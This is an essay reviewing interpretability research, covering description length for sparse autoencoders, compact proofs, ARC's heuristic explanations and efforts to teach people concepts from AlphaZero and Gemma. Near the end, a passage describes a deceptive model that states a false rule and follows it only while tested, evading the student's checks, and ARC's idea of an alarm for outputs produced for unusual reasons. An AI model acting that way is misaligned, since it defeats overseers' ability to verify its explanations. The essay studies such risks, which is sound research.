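The minimum description length principle gives this idea a precise form. Among competing explanations *E* of some data *D*, it prefers the one with the smallest value of

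*L*(*E*) + *L*(*D* | *E*),

where *L*(*E*) is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down and *L*(*D* | *E*) is the number needed to specify whatever the explanation leaves out. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A vague explanation does badly on the second term and a bloated one on the first.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. A rule that predicts most of them is shorter, but it needs a list of exceptions, and picking out one answer from 1,000 takes about 10 bits:

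| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of all the answers | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Short rule | 40 | 50 | 500 | 540 |
| Longer rule | 120 | 5 | 50 | 170 |
| Longer rule with five extra clauses of 20 bits | 220 | 0 | 0 | 220 |

The longer rule has the best balance of accuracy and complexity. The last explanation is perfectly accurate, but each of its five extra clauses adds more complexity than removing one exception justifies. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar calculation to define what the physicist David Deutsch calls a "hard-to-vary" explanation. No small edit to such an explanation improves this balance, so its defenders cannot rescue it from bad results by adding clauses.

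Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the friend uses the second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, to rebuild the activations. If *k* features are active out of a dictionary of *m*, and each strength takes *b* bits, the message needs at most about

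*k*(*b* + log₂ *m*) bits.

For one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they took an existing autoencoder with 65 of its 25,000 features active for each token (a word or piece of a word). They allowed 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.61 bits to identify the feature, so each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.61), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

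Their third case is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they appear to have multiplied 7 by the 1,999 bits needed to pick the entry. Their formula adds the two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. The sparse autoencoder still produces the shortest message, though by a much smaller margin. The comparison also makes the autoencoder look better than it is, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations and its 1,405 bits don't cover the rest. The friend also needs the decoder, but the sender transmits it only once, so its size hardly matters for a long text.

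Description length can also decide how finely to divide features. Suppose "red" and "round" each apply to 10 per cent of inputs. An autoencoder could have one feature for each, or three features for "red only", "round only" and "both". Researchers usually train autoencoders to keep as few features active as possible, and that always favours the three-way split. Description length favours it only if the two properties often occur together:

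| How often both apply | Active features per input: two features | Three features | Bits per input: two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs (strongly linked) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The narrowest learned small fragments, and the widest learned features that looked like whole digits from the training set. An autoencoder of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. People would probably have chosen the strokes too, but the calculation did not use human preferences.

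A shorter description is not always a better explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that each feature make sense separately, partly because people cannot keep vast numbers of combinations in mind. Their standard thus still depends partly on a human limitation, although reasoning about features that all depended on one another would also be harder for a program. Their method chooses among autoencoders after training, so it requires training several, and the GPT-2 calculation covers a single layer. In 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi still described the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

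### Compact proofs

A second criterion is what an explanation allows somebody to prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with 8,320 weights and a different random starting point, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

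The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a great deal of computation. Gross and colleagues studied the networks to find a shorter proof. Attention, the step in a transformer that sets how much weight each item in the input gets, gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered. The networks then copied the numbers with the most weight to their output.

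They turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. One group of strategies uses the fact that order hardly matters, and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Others also simplify the network's internal tables. Each strategy produces a lower bound, a figure that the network's true accuracy is certain to equal or exceed. These are the averages for three of them, with the computation rounded to the nearest power of two:

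| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still but guarantees much less. Without one mathematical refinement, its guarantee fell to 34.9 per cent for about the same computation.

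The method automatically penalises unfaithful explanations. For everything the explanation leaves out, the proof assumes the values that would be worst for the network's performance. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it is weak because so much of the proof relies on worst-case assumptions. Making the explanation more persuasive does not strengthen the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and reported suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for a given proof length.

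Worst-case assumptions also limit the method. If the four numbers are 10, 9, 9 and 9, the 10 gets only slightly more attention than the three 9s together, so a small unexplained error could give the 9s more. A proof has to allow for errors combining in the most damaging way, though they rarely do, and the allowance grows with every component. Gross and colleagues call these unexplained errors "structureless" noise and identify them as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

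*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later work by Wu and colleagues, who applied compact proofs to the mathematical tasks on which researchers had published conflicting explanations. They found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof. The paper itself aims to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It shows how to build one from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once, and mainly uses a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The guarantee carries some information for a single layer of one type, but for the whole model it is still vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

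Other researchers use proofs to extend their findings beyond the particular inputs they studied. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention, such as which items receive the most, for every input within a certain distance of a given one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and proves that they work across continuous ranges of inputs. It relies on general-purpose neural network verifiers, which it describes as still limited for state-of-the-art models.

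### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has looked for explanations that avoid the worst-case assumption. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. A proof must cover the case where they all have the same sign, so it can only guarantee a total error of at most 100. If the errors are independent, the total is typically around 10, the square root of 100.

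In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed reasoning in this second way, using heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, one assumes that quantities are unrelated and revises the estimate when someone gives a specific reason to think otherwise. The estimate is not guaranteed, and a later argument can overturn it, but it can be realistic where a proof gives a useless answer.

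In *Formal Verification, Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested scoring such explanations by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once somebody accepts it. Lower scores are better, and the score closely resembles description length.

ARC does not require a heuristic explanation to be readable by people. The explanation could be as large as the model, with one program to find it and another to use it. The second program might compare each new output with the explanation and raise an alarm if the model had produced that output for an unusual reason. Like the hospital's alarm for unnamed activations, this would be human-centred without being anthropocentric.

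The idea is ambitious but much less developed. In *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC published a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. The largest network its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had worked hard on one with 432 without success. These figures reflect only what the researchers understood, so a program might do better, but ARC has yet to show one that can explain a large language model.

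### Human theory and human purposes

The strongest reason to doubt the model-first view is that people's assumptions enter every explanation, even those that no person judges. To measure an explanation's length in bits, someone has to choose a language to write it in. A rule about prime numbers is shorter in a language that has a word for "prime", so Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to a background theory. Gross and colleagues chose to prove claims about accuracy and to treat all sequences as equally likely.

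Philosophers call observations theory-laden if they depend on what the observer already assumes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which can only represent activations as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength, with a few directions active at a time. A researcher who uses one therefore assumes that features are linear and sparse, even though the features may seem to come straight from the data because nobody supplied any labels. If a network stored the day of the week as a position on a circle, an autoencoder might produce seven separate features that don't show the circle.

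Some designs keep only the strongest features or discard any below a threshold, which also assumes that weak features are seldom important. Researchers have to make some assumptions, because work on learning without labels has shown that the data alone do not determine how to separate the underlying factors.

Explanations are also value-laden, since the best one depends on what people want to use it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob, known as Dmitry's Koan: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the short rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time, which may be good enough for somebody who wants a rough idea of the model, but a person who can tolerate errors in only 1 per cent of cases needs the longer rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the koan to how precision is measured, because an error of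 a given size in the activations may be harmless or disastrous depending on which activations it affects.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single correct set of parts. A larger sparse autoencoder often splits a feature that a smaller one represents as one, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where one mechanistic explanation may treat a neuron firing as a single event and another may treat it as a process involving many ion channels. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

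This is a serious problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that the ur-explanation is unique. Their argument from successful prediction does not establish uniqueness, since explanations at two levels of detail could both predict well and both be approximately true. But the model-first view does not need uniqueness, because two explanations of the same model can differ in detail and subject, and each can still be wrong about the model.

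### Testing the assumptions

Defenders of this view can accept that every explanation contains human theory and still argue that researchers can test the theory without asking whether people find the result natural. If features are sparse and linear, an autoencoder should rebuild the activations accurately. Putting the rebuilt activations into the model should leave its outputs almost unchanged, and deleting a feature should alter the behaviour that the feature supposedly drives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that some features help to rebuild the activations but have little effect on what the model does. Such features fail the last test, so they may reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

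*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested the related assumption that one can understand features separately. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at each neuron in certain layers contributed on average only 30 per cent of the total from all features. Keeping just the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved about 10 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered. The assumption largely failed, on a test that took no account of how the features looked to people.

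The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions between features. With a moderate penalty, the strongest feature alone preserved 63 per cent. Because the penalty pushes the crosscoder towards descriptions with separate features, this result does not show that the original network keeps its features separate. It does show that researchers can change an assumption and measure the benefits and drawbacks.

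The same reply applies to purposes. Reasonable engineers will choose to tolerate different amounts of error, but once an engineer has set a limit, whether an explanation stays within it depends on the model, not on the engineer's taste.

Researchers can only test assumptions they have thought of. They can tell from a vacuous guarantee that an explanation is missing something, but not what it is missing, and someone who has only looked for linear features may not know what else to try. People therefore still have to supply the hypotheses, even where they use experiments on the model to choose between them.

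Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be both faithful and understandable to people. They rely on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand what matters in a network's behaviour. If the conjecture is false, only programs will be able to use some faithful explanations. An engineer could still use these to trigger an alarm or prove a bound, but a person refused a loan could not use them to contest the decision.

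## The view that people should learn the machine's concepts

If a faithful explanation depends on concepts its readers lack, the readers could learn them. Researchers who take this view, many of them at Google DeepMind, want the field's researchers to spend less effort translating models into familiar terms and more teaching people what the models have learned.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

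Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represent human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. *H* contains people's concepts and knowledge, along with the abilities these make possible, and *M* contains the machine's. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is what both have, such as the idea in chess that a king needs protection. *H* − *M* is what only people have, and *M* − *H* contains concepts that a model uses but people do not yet have.

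Their example of something in *M* − *H* is the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win.

Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has tried to "shoehorn" *M* into the overlap, with limited success. They were partly criticising their own earlier work, since five of the six had contributed to McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. That paper looked for human chess concepts inside DeepMind's program AlphaZero and found many strong correspondences, even though AlphaZero had learned by playing itself and had never seen a human game. Because the search was limited to human concepts, it could not have found any others.

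The charge of anthropocentrism is justified for methods that start from a list of human concepts, and for the habit of giving every feature an English label. It is less justified for sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, and it hardly applies to compact proofs.

### Why new words might help

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, treat understanding as a problem of communication. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect that even the concepts the two seem to share would differ on close inspection. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

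Been Kim also co-wrote the 2017 definition of interpretability as explanation in terms a human can understand. Under the new proposal, explanations are still meant for people, but people can expand their present vocabulary to understand them. This makes the proposal as human-centred as the older definition but less anthropocentric.

Hewitt and colleagues think familiar words encourage confirmation bias, because researchers want to find human-like things in networks. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment*ₘ*, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The reminder is useful but weak, because the label still contains "sentiment" and a busy reader may ignore the subscript.

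They are also less ready than most to dismiss the older explanation methods that failed the test with random weights. They suggest that the outputs for trained and random networks might differ in ways that neither people nor their metrics can detect. This is possible, but it is not a reason to trust the methods until someone finds a measure that distinguishes the outputs.

A word also needs a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" is specific but still useful in many conversations. For AlphaZero, the full list of calculations behind a move is too detailed, while saying that it readily gives up pieces for a better position is too vague to let anyone predict or control it. Hewitt and colleagues want words between these extremes, for concepts just beyond what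 the learner already understands. The idea of teaching just beyond current understanding comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

They answer four opposing views. One is that the gap will close by itself, since larger models keep getting better at human tasks. They reply that models may seem to converge with people as they approach human ability, but will probably diverge again once they surpass it. This reply assumes that better performance comes from different concepts, which isn't always true. Schut and colleagues list computing power as another source of superhuman ability, and a program could beat people by applying human concepts to millions more positions.

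Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe a new idea by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, which makes their position more modest than their paper's title suggests, but they think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Someone without the word "house", for example, would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

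Other critics would prefer an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such a map could keep up with larger models. They also point out that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not meaningfully understand how its nervous system works.

The last group of critics wants an exact mechanical account with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask what level of detail this requires, since one could describe a network by its layers, its individual units, the silicon it runs on or the atoms in the silicon. They add that people may not be able to learn the parts identified in this way. But description length can help researchers choose a level of detail without consulting readers, as it did when Ayonrinde and colleagues arrived at pen strokes for handwritten digits. So the need for abstraction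 does not by itself show that people must set the level.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn something from *M* − *H*. They chose chess because centuries of games give a good record of what people know, and because it is easy to measure how well someone plays.

AlphaZero has a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure, which uses the network to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues first looked for layers of the network where AlphaZero's games might contain something that human games lacked. They passed positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, about 5 per cent fewer. A direction is only a rough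 proxy for a concept, but the difference helped them choose where to search.

They then collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve things the program had learned near the end of its training. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered and rejected.

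A concept, in their method, is a vector *v*, a list of numbers with one entry for each activation in the layer. Multiplying each entry by the matching activation and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and *z*ₜ⁻ for those of a rejected one. The method looks for the *v* that makes

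‖*v*‖₁ as small as possible, with *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the entries of *v*, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small tends to push most entries to zero, so the concept involves few activations. The inequality is reversed for some plans, which work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

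A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the following made-up example requires the chosen continuation to score at least 1 more than the rejected one. It has three activations and two steps:

| Step | Chosen activations | Rejected activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (0, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 4) | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |

The vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.25) separates the continuations by exactly 1 at both steps, and the absolute values of its entries sum to 1.25. The vector (0, 0, 0.5) gives the same separation with a sum of 0.5, so the method picks it, and the concept depends only on the third activation.

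Many vectors found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them, first by whether the concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions that exemplified it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

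Schut and colleagues then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so after both filters fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original concepts were left.

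"Novel" here means poorly represented in AlphaZero's encoding of human games. A grandmaster might therefore already know a "novel" idea but never play it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent. The teaching test shows that the chosen positions make good lessons, but not that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the vector. To show that, researchers would have to change the activations along the vector and see whether the move changed.

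### Four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

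| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the second phase. Overall, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

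Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because their published totals imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the larger standard error, but the 13 results came from only four people, so they are not really independent.

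More seriously, the study had no comparison group. The players could have improved because they had become used to this kind of puzzle, or because the second phase taught them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely with elite players, who already search for unobvious ideas. They also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Their experiment on networks did include a control, in which some student networks learned from random AlphaZero positions. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

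One of the puzzles partly shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero, playing White, first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the standard piece values, and still have the better position, whereas White would be lost without Black's pawn on h6.

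Chess players already know the parts of this plan, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines and applies them. They admit that it is unclear to humans exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. That player may have learned AlphaZero's concept or a looser sense that quiet moves can prepare sacrifices, and a test with four puzzles can't show which.

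Hewitt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". By "alien" they seem to mean only unfamiliar. The participants were four of the world's best players, the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas, so the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary club player could learn, and even weaker evidence about concepts that nobody could learn.

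### Putting an engine's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues point out that their method produces no written description of the concepts, so the grandmasters learned from examples. Language models might supply such a description. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) expresses the hope that superhuman models will speed up human learning now that they can justify their actions in English.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested how well current language models explain the preferences of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. They took 100 positions from master-level games, each with a good move and a weaker alternative, and had Stockfish play on from both. A language model then saw four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the alternative, and wrote a rule that was true of the first group and false of the second. Press and Golubev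 tested the rule on new positions of both kinds and on a third kind, in which a later mistake in the good move's continuation had lost the advantage. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy across the three kinds.

The models mostly relied on details of the board. In one example, a rule that Black has a pawn on d6 separated the two groups but was just as true after the advantage had gone. Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 per cent. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of more general rules, keeping those that held more often in winning than in losing positions across 200,000 examples. Choosing explanations from these libraries raised the average to 29.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 20.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

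These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 35 per cent, because the measure heavily penalises a rule that gives nearly the same answer everywhere. When 15 titled players compared explanations from the two methods, they preferred the library's in 60 per cent of 232 choices. The confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so the players may have had no real preference.

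Many of the library's rules concern things every player knows, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. A few are less familiar, such as one of Opus 5's rules, which picks out positions where a much larger share of the opponent's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. Chess players have no standard word for this, but one sentence can explain it, which supports the objection that existing vocabulary can explain many of the machine's concepts.

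Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. A player could therefore learn a sound idea from one of these rules even if Stockfish chose the move for another reason. That would not matter to a player who only wants to improve, but it would matter to someone who wants to know how the engine works.

### Teaching a model a new word

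Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried out their proposal in small trials with Google's Gemma language model. In one, they tried to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer. They had it write and score several answers to each question, then trained a new word, good*ₘ*, on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good*ₘ*", but refused when asked for one that was "extremely not good*ₘ*", saying the recipe might be unsafe. It scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which a developer might want to know.

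A fuller study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, October 2025), added invented words to the vocabulary of a small version of Gemma. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers gave each new word the same embedding as an unrelated existing word, then adjusted only the new words' embeddings during training. Each training example consisted of a question, the request "Give me a [new word] answer", and an answer with the desired property, such as being one sentence long. The model behaves as it did before training when a prompt contains none of the new words.

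They measured success by how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples the word closed:

(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 2 sentences would close 98 per cent of the gap (40.9/41.7).

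The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant. It had never seen a definition, so an accurate answer would mean that training on examples had also taught it to describe them. They tested the descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the new word and checking whether Gemma behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The results below are percentages of the gap closed, where a figure above 100 means that the effect was stronger than in the training examples:

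| Target behaviour | New word | Long description | First-choice synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The long descriptions did well, but Gemma had help from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into a single instruction. Gemini could therefore draw on how Gemma wrote as well as what it wrote about the word. The researchers suspect that for "like", Gemini may simply have detected that Gemma used the word more often.

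A description can also pass this test without being right. The target behaviour in the last row was to give incorrect answers, but the description given to Gemma was to reply with a random word or string of characters, truncate its answers and make spelling mistakes. This closed 127 per cent of the gap because such replies are certainly incorrect, but a reader would expect gibberish from the description rather than a confident false statement. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, plug-in evaluation tests behavioural faithfulness and does not compare what happens inside the model.

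In an informal experiment, researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and its list oddly included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been trained on the new word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

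Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that reliably produces the same behaviour in a model as another word, though the two seem unrelated to people. The phrasing of the request alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, since "record", another suggested synonym, closed none of the gap. But people already have the concept behind "lack", which is brevity. Only the association between the word and the concept is strange, so this is not an example from *M* − *H*.

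Some of the other synonyms may reflect the starting words used in the method. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Repeating the experiment with different starting words would show how many of the synonyms reflect what the model learned.

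The target that comes closest to a machine's own concept was an answer to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this property but would struggle to recognise it by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the request included a trained word, compared with 28 per cent when it included five examples instead. So the word communicated the concept to Gemma, but no person learned to recognise it. None of these experiments measured whether a new word improved anyone's understanding.

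Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, about the same as an ordinary instruction (94.8 per cent). A new word for answers suited to children closed 69.2 per cent, less than the instruction (85.7 per cent). Using both new words together reduced the effect on child-friendliness to 23.4 per cent. Hewitt and colleagues combined new words more successfully, especially after training on more varied requests.

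For familiar concepts, then, plain English works about as well as new words. This is unsurprising and doesn't count against using new words for concepts that English can't easily express. But the existing experiments have mostly tested the method on familiar concepts, where it is least needed.

Park and colleagues also found that Mistral sometimes made up other words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", when they asked about the new word for the child-friendly concept. It defined "poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, since the model's training included no examples of producing it.

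### The model as a teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should itself teach people to understand it, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative over a long conversation, keeping track of what the person knows and finds confusing, so that the person gradually forms a better picture of the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts.

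They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It might then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. This would address one limit of the grandmaster study, in which players saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not ask what was wrong with their own.

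They also propose a test of whether the student has learned. If the concept is the model's standard for a good response, the student reads new responses after the conversation and predicts how the model will rate each one. The researchers then compare the predictions with the model's ratings. This is a version of Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task, and it needs a baseline. Gemma scored most of its own answers 4 out of 5, so a student who had learned nothing could do well by always guessing 4. It would help to test students before and after the conversation, and to include a control group who talked to the model about something else.

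Where nobody can look up the model's verdict, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the student gets better at a task, such as winning chess games. This works well in chess because the rules determine the winner and an engine can check a lesson within seconds. But suppose a medical model identified a possible early sign of a disease, one that no doctor recognised. Checking it could take years of follow-up, and in the meantime doctors who had learned the sign would agree with the model more often whether or not the sign was real. The grandmasters' scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero, but there was overwhelming independent evidence that AlphaZero plays better chess than they do.

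Conversations are also difficult to study because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects, the interpretation depends on the path a conversation takes, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. Kim and colleagues accept this, and call the method "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the person's replies are part of the procedure. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for students during development, which would be cheaper, but a lesson that works on a language model may not work on a person. They also suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check.

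The method also depends heavily on the model as a teacher. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* points out that a model's fluent account of its reasons need not match the computation that produced its answer. Kim and colleagues agree that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain its rules. The prediction test offers some protection against such honest mistakes. If a model says it prefers concise answers but consistently gives higher marks to flowery ones, a student who believes it will predict its marks poorly.

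A deceptive model is harder to detect, because it could describe a false rule and then follow that rule whenever it was tested. The student's predictions would be accurate until the model had a reason to behave differently. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery, and looking for contradictions between its explanations and the effects of the changes. They have not yet tried this, and they recommend inspective methods instead for high-stakes safety work.

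## The view that reliable results need no human understanding

Some philosophers think people are justified in believing a method's results if the method is reliable, and that people can find out whether it is reliable without following its steps. They apply this view to much of what computers produce. For example, a chess player can test a lesson from AlphaZero by playing games, without learning how the program chose its moves.

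### Humphreys on instruments and computers

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed this position in work on computer simulations, before neural networks were common in science. *Extending Ourselves* (Humphreys, 2004) compares computers with scientific instruments. A radio telescope detects waves that nobody can see, and other instruments process its signals before an astronomer looks at the result, but astronomers still count what they learn as knowledge. Computers similarly extend mathematics by solving equations that nobody could work through by hand. Human calculation should therefore no more limit what scientists can work out than human eyesight limits what they can observe. Humphreys concluded that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard of correctness.

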